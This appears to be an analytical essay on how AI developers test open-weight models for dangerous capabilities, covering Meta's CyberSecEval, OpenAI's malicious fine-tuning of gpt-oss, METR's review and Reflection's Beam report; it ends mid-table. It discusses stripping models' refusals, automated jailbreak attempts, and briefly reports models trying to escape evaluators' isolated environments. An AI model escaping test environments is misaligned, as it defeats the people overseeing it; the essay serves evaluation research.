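In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* (2025), Stein-Perlman argues that the rerun shows Meta's inference was "invalid". A low score is evidence that a model can't do a task only if there is good reason to think a better set-up would not raise the score much. Meta had no evidence of this, and Google's researchers raised one score twentyfold within two months.

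He describes the inference as being about Meta's own models, but GPT-4 Turbo was the model that jumped from 5 to 100 percent. That result undermines Meta's conclusion, which covered language models in general, but it is weaker evidence about Llama 3. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 0.21 on the buffer overflow tests even with Naptime and 20 attempts, and a Llama model that was poor at using tools might also have gained little.

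The critics did not claim that the models were dangerous. AI Lab Watch accepts that the model in the rerun lacked dangerous cyber capabilities and faults only Meta's reasoning. Glazunov and Brand wrote that language models still needed substantial progress before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. Meta's test problems always contained a flaw and a known way to reach it, whereas much of the work in real software is finding where to look.

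So Meta may have reached a true conclusion from a test that could not support it. A high score on the test would also have been weak evidence of danger. Bhatt and colleagues had written that if models could reliably solve such problems, it would indicate "a significant breakthrough in exploiting vulnerabilities". Two months later, GPT-4 Turbo solved every buffer overflow problem when given enough attempts, and the people who got that result called the research "admittedly rather basic".

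Those judgments apply to the models of 2024. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) reported that models were getting better at trying to break out of the isolated environments where evaluators run them. Evaluators can learn more from environments that resemble real company systems, but such tests are harder to run safely when a model tries to escape. Testing a model at full strength has therefore become harder even for careful evaluators.

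### What Meta changed in the next version

Meta knew about the rerun when it published *CyberSecEval 3* in July 2024, alongside Llama 3.1. Wan and colleagues cite Naptime, agree that tools and multi-step set-ups can improve results, and say they plan to explore them in future work. They list the lack of tools and more complex agent designs among the study's limitations. But for the software-flaw tests, they kept the simple prompting that Glazunov and Brand had criticized. Stein-Perlman objects that Meta admitted the problem and then used the same method, so the new results still don't show what the models can do.

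Without tools, Meta's Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo on these tests by 22 or 23 percent (the paper gives both figures). Tools had earlier raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in one category from 0.05 to 1.00, so an obvious next step was to give Llama 3 405B the same tools. Wan and colleagues instead reported incremental progress and no breakthrough.

They also wrote that finding flaws in real software takes multi-step reasoning with feedback from analysis tools, which they considered beyond language models at the time. Naptime had just shown that models could use such feedback, though only on small test programs.

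Stein-Perlman overstates the problem in a 2024 post by writing that CyberSecEval 3 "still does no elicitation". In the paper's test of autonomous hacking, Llama 3 could issue commands on one computer, read the results and choose its next command as it tried to break into another. It never successfully exploited a weakness in 85 runs. For the phishing tests, Meta used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that safety training would not lower the scores, a practice Stein-Perlman recommends.

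Wan and colleagues did not try chain-of-thought prompting or other advanced prompting methods in the hacking test. They acknowledge that malicious users who put more effort into prompts, tools or further training might do better, but they still rate the risk of autonomous attacks as low because of the model's "very limited assessed capabilities". That rating assumes the extra effort would add little, and they did not measure how much it would add.

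Weak testing can also distort comparisons between models. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 on the buffer overflow tests and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.02. With Naptime, they scored 0.21 and 0.99. A developer who used only the simple prompt would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Giving every model the same weak test is fair only if better testing would raise their scores by about the same amount, and here it raised Gemini's score far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

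### Where the criticism does not apply

Meta's record on elicitation is mixed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that in Meta's chemical and biological trial of Llama 3, teams with the model could use it to search the web, read PDFs, retrieve passages from hundreds of scientific papers and run code in Python and Wolfram Alpha. Participants could also rephrase a question or challenge a bad answer, which Meta's automated software tests did not allow. The limits of CyberSecEval are therefore not grounds for dismissing this trial, but the paper does not state whether participants used a version of the model without refusal training.

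Companies that keep their weights private also sometimes test their models poorly. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.21 for the older Claude 3.6 Sonnet. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. AI Lab Watch notes that METR's testing method raised the score much more than Anthropic's new model did. Anthropic said differences in infrastructure made the scores not directly comparable, and Stein-Perlman concedes he has not investigated how METR calculated its figure, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap.

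He makes similar complaints about Google DeepMind, which blocked internet access for security reasons when it tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on hacking challenges, and which reported little about its other methods. His 2024 post ranks DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic well above Meta on dangerous-capability testing, though he says he endorses the ranking only weakly.

Underestimating a model's capabilities is a more serious mistake for an open-weight release, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterward. Stein-Perlman accepts weak elicitation if the developer leaves a large enough safety margin, and he says the right size depends partly on whether the developer can correct a mistake after release. But he also thinks further training, chain-of-thought reasoning and basic tools can improve results so much that developers have to use them in testing, whatever the margin.

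### What a reader needs to know

AI Lab Watch's examples of weak elicitation suggest that a developer should report which tools the model had, how many attempts it made and how the developer combined those attempts into a score. The developer should also report how often the model gave up early or lost marks for a badly formatted answer. If another group has got a higher score from the same model, the developer should mention it and explain the difference.

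A list of methods may not be enough, because two developers can both say they gave the model tools and still get very different results. Stein-Perlman suggests running the model on a public test for which other groups have published strong results. A developer that matches those results has shown some skill at elicitation, even if it keeps its methods private. Stein-Perlman would also like companies to publish a random sample of transcripts, so that outsiders can see why the model failed.

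McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the exact version of the model tested, the safety measures active during the test, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. They also ask for results under alternative conditions, which would show how much the score depends on the set-up. They wrote their standard for chemical and biological tests but expect most of it to work for cyber tests too. The standard covers only how well a developer reports a test, so a developer could meet it despite poor elicitation, as long as it described the methods in full.

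A developer also has to say what it expects attackers to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies on whether their efforts to elicit a model's capabilities match those of likely attackers. One company received 75 percent for a policy that names fine-tuning, tools and groups of cooperating agents. It lost marks because it did not specify the resources it assumed attackers would have.

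By these standards, Meta disclosed a great deal about CyberSecEval 2. It published the tests and the code, which allowed Google's researchers to repeat the work and find the problems. For Llama 4, Meta said it had tested the models for biological and cyber capabilities, but AI Lab Watch found that the company had not shared the results, so outsiders could not repeat the tests.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Meta among seven companies whose safety policies now address elicitation. In 2026 Meta began working with Irregular, a firm that tests AI models against realistic hacking tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes multi-stage scenarios that are much closer to a real attack than the small programs used in 2024. However, Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights, so these more demanding tests covered a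 model that Meta could still restrict or withdraw.

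## Testing the released model or the one an attacker can make

Prompts and tools can raise a model's score without changing the model, but an attacker who has the weights can also retrain it. A low-risk claim therefore needs a third premise, that the developer tested the version attackers will have. The Center for AI Policy disputed this premise for Llama 3.1 in July 2024. As far as it could tell from Meta's technical report, Meta had tested only the version with refusal training. Other researchers had already removed the safeguards from an earlier Meta model, Llama 2, for $200. The Center saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether Llama 3.1 could help with biological weapons once its safeguards were removed.

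The group was right to hedge, because Meta did use "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 in its phishing tests. The objection is strongest for Meta's chemical and biological trial. Meta did not make clear whether the teams in that trial had a version with refusal training. If they did, the model may have declined some of their requests, and the trial would partly have measured how well the refusals worked.

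### Hidden ability and added ability

Retraining can raise a model's score on a dangerous task by removing refusals that hid an ability the model already had, or by teaching it something new. Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a set of dangerous questions because it refuses most of them. If a copy that never refuses scores 70 percent, and a copy that has also had extra biology training scores 80 percent, then the refusals hid 50 points of ability and the extra training added 10.

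Removing a model's refusals is easy, while adding ability takes specialist data, skill and much more computing power. A developer can often count refusals to tell whether they are distorting a test result, but it can only learn what further training would add by doing that training.

Refusals also affect some tests far more than others. Models rarely refuse the harmless questions about laboratory work in many biology benchmarks, but they may refuse almost everything in a test made up of explicit requests for help with an attack.

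In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization FAR.AI measured how much of a model's ability its refusals hide, across models of different sizes. They studied five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and five Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and compared each original model with copies whose safeguards they had removed. The largest Llama model was the Llama 3.1 model that the Center for AI Policy had complained about.

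They tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions are mostly harmless, but they cover knowledge related to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. The researchers looked at which of the four options the model rated most probable, so a model could not hide its knowledge by refusing. They measured compliance separately, with open-ended dangerous requests, and multiplied the two results:

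effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

A model with 85 percent accuracy would score 0.034 if it complied with 4 percent of dangerous requests and 0.81 if it complied with 95 percent of them.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards had little effect on it. Removing them did raise compliance with dangerous biology requests, from typically less than 5 percent to as much as 95 percent. All but one of the original Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size. Without safeguards, larger models scored higher, so the difference, which Dombrowski and colleagues call the "safety gap", widened with model size. The Qwen models followed the same pattern.

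A developer that tested only the safeguarded versions could therefore release a series of increasingly knowledgeable models and see almost no change in their scores. Raw accuracy understates the growth in knowledge, because random guessing gets a quarter of the questions right. Corrected for guessing, the smallest Llama model scored about 40 percent and the largest about 80 percent.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. The product overstates the danger if a model knows the harmless facts in WMDP but answers dangerous requests badly. The study covers only two families of models, and their safeguards were not designed to resist retraining. Removing safeguards could also damage a model. One of the two removal techniques lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss was smaller in larger models and the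 other technique caused almost none. In a shorter account of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (2025), they add that their small datasets may not bring out everything a model can do.

These measurements cover only abilities that the models' refusals had hidden. Altering the models made them comply with more requests without adding to their knowledge, so the study does not estimate how much ability a determined attacker could add.

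### Meta's assumption about Code World Model

Meta first published its safety report on Code World Model in September 2025, fourteen months after the Center for AI Policy's complaint. The report still included no tests of malicious fine-tuning. Meta cited OpenAI's recent work as an example of such testing, and a version of the report dated May 2026 still describes this testing as something to explore in future.

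Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch replied that Meta's reason, the assumption of a non-expert attacker, makes no sense for an open-weight model. One expert can remove the model's refusals or train it in dangerous skills, then publish the changed weights, so the person who misuses the model doesn't need to know how to train one. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, with the refusals removed.

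He did not claim the omission had changed Meta's results. He thought models would rarely refuse most of Meta's tests, partly because some questions were deliberately harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. He also conceded that further dangerous training might not matter to Meta's comparison, since attackers could retrain existing open models too.

Meta's figures mostly support him on refusals in biology and chemistry. The models refused too few questions for refusals to have hidden much of their ability. On the WMDP questions, gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6 percent in biology and 1.7 percent in chemistry, and the other three models refused none. On two of Meta's private biology tests, gpt-oss refused 3 to 4 percent.

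The hacking tests are less clear. Sometimes a model described a general approach to a challenge instead of using its tools to carry it out. Meta thinks safety training may have caused these "soft refusals", and it accepts that a more comprehensive evaluation would include malicious fine-tuning. It noticed several soft refusals from gpt-oss-120b on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges. That model solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, while each of the other models solved one in eight.

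Wallace and colleagues, however, report that gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's own hacking tests. OpenAI and Meta may have counted refusals differently, because a model that gives vague advice has not explicitly declined. If soft refusals did lower the gpt-oss score in Meta's tests, removing them would raise the baseline and make Code World Model look safer by comparison. Leaving out malicious fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make the model under review look safer.

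The point about retraining existing models holds only if retraining would help all the models by similar amounts, and Meta did not measure that. Model size could also matter. Code World Model has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, so an attacker would need much less memory to retrain Meta's model. Wallace and colleagues list ease of fine-tuning among the things that benchmark scores leave out.

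### OpenAI retrains its own model

OpenAI has given the fullest answer to this objection so far. In its study of gpt-oss, published a month before Meta's report, it tried to build the version of the model that a capable attacker would build, and then tested it.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could retrain it extensively. The budget is at least 5,000 times the $200 that the Center for AI Policy cited, because OpenAI wanted to measure the abilities that retraining could add as well as those already hidden in the model.

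The researchers trained gpt-oss-120b mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. They first produced an "anti-refusal" copy, which refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. Then they trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on web searching and on a mix of public and internal biology questions. It also used its o3 model to plant errors in laboratory protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. Assembling some of this material took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

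The researchers mainly compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. If the retrained model was no more capable, OpenAI could argue that it was below High too. The researchers also tested three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Human expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open models |
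|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge: practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% (experts' most common answer) | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published protocols | 54% (80th percentile) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
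| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 specialists | Lower | Significantly higher than all three |

On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after retraining it passed the expert baseline. A reader who saw only the first score might have wrongly concluded that the model knew nothing useful about the subject.

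The retrained model still fell short of the experts on the tests that involve finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it for that skill. The results on SecureBio's four tests were slightly less reassuring. On average, OpenAI's retrained versions did about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for that comparison.

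Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to removing refusals and to the browsing tool, so the study mainly revealed ability the model already had and added rather little. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively with reinforcement learning before release, and the researchers did not expect more of it to transform the model. An attacker might gain more from a model whose developer had done less of this training.

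OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned by filtering hazardous biosecurity material out of the training data and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To see whether this had worked, the researchers made an anti-refusal version of o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two models did about equally well in biology, so halving the data had apparently done little to limit gpt-oss's ability there. Wallace and colleagues suggest this may also mean that an attacker couldn't quickly gain much by training the model on more biology text.

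### Little improvement in hacking

The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 challenges and gave it a terminal, security software and web access. On professional-level challenges it did slightly better than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and both scored below o3. In simulated networks, where a model has to link several steps into a complete attack, every model scored zero unless the researchers supplied hints.

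The model had no refusals to remove, and browsing hardly helped. It did not try to browse in 74 percent of attempts, and it found information that advanced the task in only 4 percent. It failed mostly because of poor general working habits, such as wasting time on slow commands and abandoning promising approaches. Other ways of drawing out more ability, including training on another model's successful attempts, added no more than four percentage points.

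An attacker can also keep trying. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Repeated attempts by the same model tend to fail in similar ways, so the researchers replaced k with k to the power α. When α is below 1, extra attempts help less than independent ones would. They fitted this curve to their results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but on a live system, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

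### How far OpenAI's result goes

OpenAI compared its retrained version of gpt-oss with other open models that it had not retrained or given the same tools. This may overstate how dangerous gpt-oss is relative to them, which would work against OpenAI's case for release. The comparison with o3 is stricter in one respect, because the biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking the public model.

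Being slightly weaker than o3 is reassuring only if o3 was well below the High threshold. METR points out that o3 was close to it, having beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. An attacker who got somewhat more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did could therefore reach the threshold.

Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why that might happen. Their training data were small and patchy, covering code-breaking puzzles well, for example, but including no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used fairly simple tools and no team of cooperating agents. They also didn't put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. On tasks that depend on knowledge, doing so might help more than reinforcement learning. The o4-mini comparison makes a quick gain from biology text seem unlikely, but they didn't test it directly.

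OpenAI did not find the true worst case and does not claim to have proved an upper bound. But the study answers the easiest objection, that the developer tested a model no serious attacker would use. Critics now have to explain what an attacker with a few million dollars would do better than OpenAI did with its own best training methods.

### What METR asked for

METR reviewed this method before OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. The early results it saw came from o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations within a scope that OpenAI had set. Seven were about elicitation, six about additional tests and one about mitigation, and three requested other information. It rated six of the 17 as urgent.

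Two of METR's urgent recommendations were that OpenAI check the reliability of ProtocolQA and train the model on more similar material. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, so it corrected the test and retested all the models. It also added the protocols with planted errors to the training. These changes made the result more convincing, because OpenAI had now trained the model for the skill that seemed to separate o3 from the experts, and the model still hadn't reached the experts' level.

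METR's other urgent requests were for:

- a clearer account of the attacker's skills, data and computing power;
- refusal rates before and after retraining;
- graphs showing how scores change when the model gets more computing time to answer;
- clear criteria for rating a model High.

METR counts the first three as implemented, although OpenAI supplied the graph of computing time for only one biology test. It considers the criteria only partly addressed, so it counts five of the six urgent recommendations as implemented.

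OpenAI says it adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to 8. METR does not list the rejected recommendations individually, but its table breaks them down by type. OpenAI implemented five of the seven recommendations on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. It fully met one of the three requests for information and did not adopt the one recommended mitigation, which METR had called a low priority. OpenAI was therefore much more willing to improve the retraining than to widen the range of tests it ran on the retrained model.

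OpenAI received 22 recommendations from its outside reviewers combined, and it acknowledges that it did not implement three labeled as highly urgent. This seems to conflict with METR's view that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations. The three may include recommendations from other reviewers, or OpenAI may have been stricter than METR about what counts as implementing one.

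### The company that retrains and republishes

OpenAI's assumptions leave out an attacker who benefits from someone else's larger budget. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss and releases the new weights. The start-up may want only a better research assistant, but a model that gets better at planning legitimate experiments may also get better at planning dangerous ones, and anyone could download it.

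METR says OpenAI did not ask it to assess whether this would be dangerous, because the start-up would have more resources than the attacker in OpenAI's threat model. Wallace and colleagues do recognize that training for general science or security work could increase dangerous abilities as a by-product, but their experiments cover that possibility only up to the assumed budget and provide no evidence about larger ones.

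This resembles AI Lab Watch's objection to Meta, since in both cases the developer considered what an attacker could do alone. But Meta left out changes that can cost a few hundred dollars, while OpenAI left out changes that cost more than several million. Far fewer people can make the expensive changes, and a company that does so has a reputation to protect and could test its model before publishing it. However, nothing obliges the company to run the tests OpenAI ran, and once it has published the weights, people who could never have afforded the changes can use them.

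OpenAI could not have tested every model that other companies might build from gpt-oss, but it could have estimated how capability rises with the amount of retraining. If the scores had levelled off well before the budget ran out, a larger budget would be less worrying. If they were still rising, the result would have depended on the budget OpenAI assumed.

### What Reflection tested on Beam

Developers have not agreed on whether to run experiments like OpenAI's. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI policy, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly. The safety chapter of Reflection's report on Beam, published more than a year after OpenAI's study, describes no version of the model that was maliciously fine-tuned or had its refusals removed.

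Reflection focused on attackers who don't change the model's weights. Gray Swan's automated attacker had up to 200 attempts to get harmful help in each scenario. It succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the biology and chemistry scenarios, but in most of the cyber scenarios. Reflection also tested Beam with instructions to ignore its safety training, and two compressed versions that run on less powerful hardware. The full model refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests, almost the same as the compressed versions' 89.7 and 88.5 percent.

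These results describe how Beam behaves for people who use it as supplied, which is useful to a business that wants to offer Beam to the public. They provide little reassurance about someone willing to retrain it, since that person would remove the refusals.

Some of Reflection's capability tests are less vulnerable to this objection. On World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of advanced problem-solving, Beam refused only 4.9 percent of the time. Excluding refusals from the scoring raised its accuracy from 37.9 to 39.8 percent and its rank from eighth to sixth among 13 models. In a test of evading companies' screening of DNA orders, Beam never refused. Stopping Beam from refusing would probably change these scores very little, though the tests can't show what further biology training would add.

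Refusals may, however, have affected Reflection's trial, in which novices used either a pre-launch version of Beam or Kimi K3. On a SecureBio test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6 percent of those it should have refused, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9 percent, so Beam may also have refused more often in the trial. Reflection does not report how many requests either model refused there. The Beam group's lower scores could therefore reflect a less capable model, more refusals or chance in a small sample. If refusals were the reason, retraining Beam to comply could close the gap.

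Irregular tested Beam's hacking ability and judged only that the model "in its tested form" did not materially alter the cyber threat landscape. But Reflection has published the weights under a license that allows people to modify them, recommends Beam as a base for fine-tuning, and has worked with partners to support fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

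## Whether the conclusion was fixed before the results

A developer that has tested the right version of a model at full strength still has to decide what the scores mean. The fourth premise of a low-risk claim is that the developer decided by a rule it set beforehand. Critics who doubt this often conflate three complaints: that the developer never published a threshold, that it changed the threshold after the results came in, and that it would have released the model whatever the tests showed.

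Anyone can check whether a developer published a threshold by reading its documents. To show that the developer moved one, a critic needs dated versions from before and after the results. To show what a company would have done with worse results, a critic needs internal records or a history of releases that went ahead after alarming scores. On the public record, missing thresholds are common and a couple of companies appear to have moved theirs, but the claim that results make no difference is based mostly on suspicion.

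### Why the threshold should come first

A company that sets a threshold in advance commits itself to a response for each possible result. For example, it might decide to withhold the weights if the model beats biologists at troubleshooting and to publish them if it doesn't, so the result still determines what happens. A company that has fixed its conclusion will publish either way, and outsiders can't infer from its decision to publish how the test went.

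A company can slide from one to the other without dishonesty. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of scoring below human experts on any one test, through bad luck or a flaw in the test. If the company names a single deciding test in advance, it will wrongly clear the model 20 percent of the time. If it runs four tests and afterwards gives the most weight to whichever one the model failed, it will wrongly clear the model whenever at least one score is low, which for independent tests happens 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent, of the time. Scores from real tests of the same model tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 20 percent. The people involved may sincerely believe that the failed test was the most realistic of the four, which is easier to believe once they have seen the scores.

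Requiring a high score on all four tests can be sound. If an attack takes four separate skills, a model that lacks one can't supply them all. But outsiders have much less reason to trust that requirement if the company adopts it after the model has passed three of the tests.

### METR's dispute with OpenAI

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss stayed below High depends on where High begins. The company's policy defines High as meaningful help to novices, which someone has to translate into scores. METR asked OpenAI for the criteria, such as which expert baselines a model would have to beat, and for the reasoning behind them. OpenAI answered that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models, available safeguards and more. Wallace and colleagues likewise leave the final judgment of risk to that process.

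METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper. This time OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High capability in biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Pre-registering a threshold means recording it before the test so that others can later check that nobody changed it, but nobody outside OpenAI can check these thresholds.

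OpenAI's two answers can both be true. Its Preparedness Framework, as METR quotes it, treats test results as indicative and allows for judgment based on all the evidence, so the company could have set fixed numbers and still been free to overrule them. If it did set them, a reader would want to know what the numbers were and whether OpenAI followed them.

The missing rule matters because OpenAI's case may have depended on a single test. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and o3 had fallen short of the experts on only one of the four biology tests, ProtocolQA. If OpenAI required a High model to beat the experts on all four, ProtocolQA alone kept o3 below High. OpenAI later judged its retrained gpt-oss by comparing it with o3, so a flaw in ProtocolQA could have undermined its verdict on both models. If the rule was different, ProtocolQA may have mattered much less. METR asked OpenAI to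 justify including the test, and OpenAI replied that ProtocolQA measured the ability to detect errors, which its other benchmarks could not measure.

OpenAI also changed the set of tests between the two models. For gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues added TroubleshootingBench and moved the virology test out of the main four, reporting SecureBio's updated version separately. o3 also scores below the experts on TroubleshootingBench, so it went from missing the expert baseline on one of four tests to missing it on two of four, though the model had not changed. The new test is further evidence that o3 is poor at finding errors, and a developer has good reason to add harder tests as models reach high scores on the old ones. But without the rule, outsiders can't tell how the change affected the verdict.

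### The terms of METR's review

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR says the approval process changed none of its conclusions and led to one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI regards drafts as confidential. METR had made the comparison when discussing OpenAI's response to the request for clear criteria.

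Readers therefore know that the draft and the paper differed in a way METR thought worth mentioning, but they don't know how. OpenAI might have dropped a threshold or only reworded a sentence, and the deletion is not evidence of either. Unfortunately, the removed passage concerned the only urgent request that METR considers not fully met.

OpenAI also limited what METR could propose. Recommendations had to concern elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. Those limits excluded most of the slower kinds of evidence, including anything like the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which participants worked for eight weeks. OpenAI asked METR to judge whether it had stated its reasons for the thresholds clearly, not whether those reasons were valid. METR also did not consider whether OpenAI should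 release the weights at all, so its involvement is not an endorsement of the release. The agreement did not stop METR from publishing its main complaint, though.

### Scores without explanations, and tests without scores

AI Lab Watch asks developers to publish their results, explain how they interpret them and say what would change their minds, which Stein-Perlman thinks should be easy. His main example is OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It did not explain how it knew the models couldn't do this yet, or what result would have shown that they could. Stein-Perlman thinks the scores suggested that o3 had dangerous abilities, and certainly didn't rule them out.

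He says o3 matched or beat the experts on three of the tests and neared the maximum on the fourth, but METR puts o3 below the experts on ProtocolQA. The difference may be because OpenAI corrected ProtocolQA after the o3 report.

AI Lab Watch has a similar complaint about Google DeepMind, which reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti supplied the comparison in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). Gemini beat human experts on three tests and may have equaled them on the other three. On one test the humans answered a harder version, so the comparison favors Gemini. Good scores on multiple-choice tests don't show that a model is dangerous, but readers need to know the scores were good to ask why DeepMind thought the model wasn't dangerous.

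Meta disclosed even less about Llama 4. AI Lab Watch had pointed out that the model's test results were missing, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, recorded the same gap in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Meta reported running expert-designed tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behavior) for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, but gave no details or figures.

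In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman writes that Meta's tests are "probably really bad", then adds that nobody can know because Meta won't say what it did. The lack of disclosure is a stronger criticism than his guess about quality. OpenAI published its scores for gpt-oss, so a critic can propose a threshold and check which side of it the model falls on, but nobody can do that for Llama 4.

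Meta has since disclosed more, first in its report on Code World Model and then, in April 2026, in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which has separate sections on governance, test set-up and the assessment of chemical and biological capabilities. But Muse Spark is a closed model, so its report doesn't supply the information missing for Llama 4.

Disclosures of this kind are hard to verify across the industry. *From Claim to Check* (2026) tried to verify 61 claims from 12 model developers' public documents, using only the information released with each claim, and could directly verify 21 percent. Ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions of the method were among the main obstacles.

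### Whether anyone moved a threshold

The clearest public example is xAI, whose draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds that were missing from the final version, published in August 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The dates are consistent with the charge that xAI changed its thresholds after seeing the results, but they don't show why it removed them, and xAI had not committed to the draft.

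AI Lab Watch found a subtler case at Anthropic. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that models had become so good at one biology benchmark that the company no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. In its next report, on Claude 4, Anthropic said its models were below the threshold on that benchmark, and AI Lab Watch points out that it didn't mention its earlier doubts. Neither Claude 4 nor Grok 4 is open-weight, so these cases show what companies sometimes do but aren't evidence about Llama or gpt-oss.

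A threshold also has to specify the exact test as well as the score, because a developer can change what the threshold means by using a different version of the test. On SecureBio's virology test, OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer, and both o1 and the newer o3 scored 59 percent. SecureBio later ran the harder version, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44 percent on that version and o1 scored 35 percent. Under a rule that called for concern whenever a new model clearly beat its predecessor, o3 would have passed on the easier version and been flagged on the harder one. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI hadn't dodged the harder version.

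No public evidence shows that OpenAI moved its threshold for gpt-oss, but outsiders would be unlikely to find out because the threshold is secret. Wallace and colleagues do disclose that they gave more weight than in earlier releases to what the model would add to existing technology, because OpenAI can do little about an open-weight model after release. That may be a sensible way to assess an open model, but how much it reassures a skeptic depends partly on whether OpenAI chose it before or after learning how gpt-oss compared with existing technology.

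### Whether any result would have stopped a release

Stein-Perlman writes that he doesn't expect test results to have much effect in practice on companies' safeguards or their decisions about training and release. He reads these reports closely, but he offers no evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI says that its results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the results could have contributed by confirming what the company already meant to do.

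OpenAI does sometimes reach the less convenient conclusion. Shortly before gpt-oss, it treated its ChatGPT Agent model as High in biology, as Wallace and colleagues mention. But this is only modest evidence that it would have done the same for gpt-oss, where it had more to lose from a High rating. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent on its own servers, so it could add safeguards and still offer the product. It could not have enforced safeguards on other people's copies of gpt-oss, so a High rating would have left it with little choice but to withhold the weights.

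The limit of 14 business days suggests that OpenAI was working to a timetable. That doesn't show that it would have ignored a bad result, since companies sometimes cancel planned launches. The most convincing evidence that results can affect the decision would be a record of a developer delaying or abandoning an open-weight release because a score crossed a threshold the developer had set in writing beforehand.

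### SaferAI's ratings judge policies

SaferAI has graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies on how well they commit the company to managing catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, meaning the company doesn't mention the practice, to 100 percent. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". The table gives the results for five companies that have published the weights of at least some of their models.

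| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analyzing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
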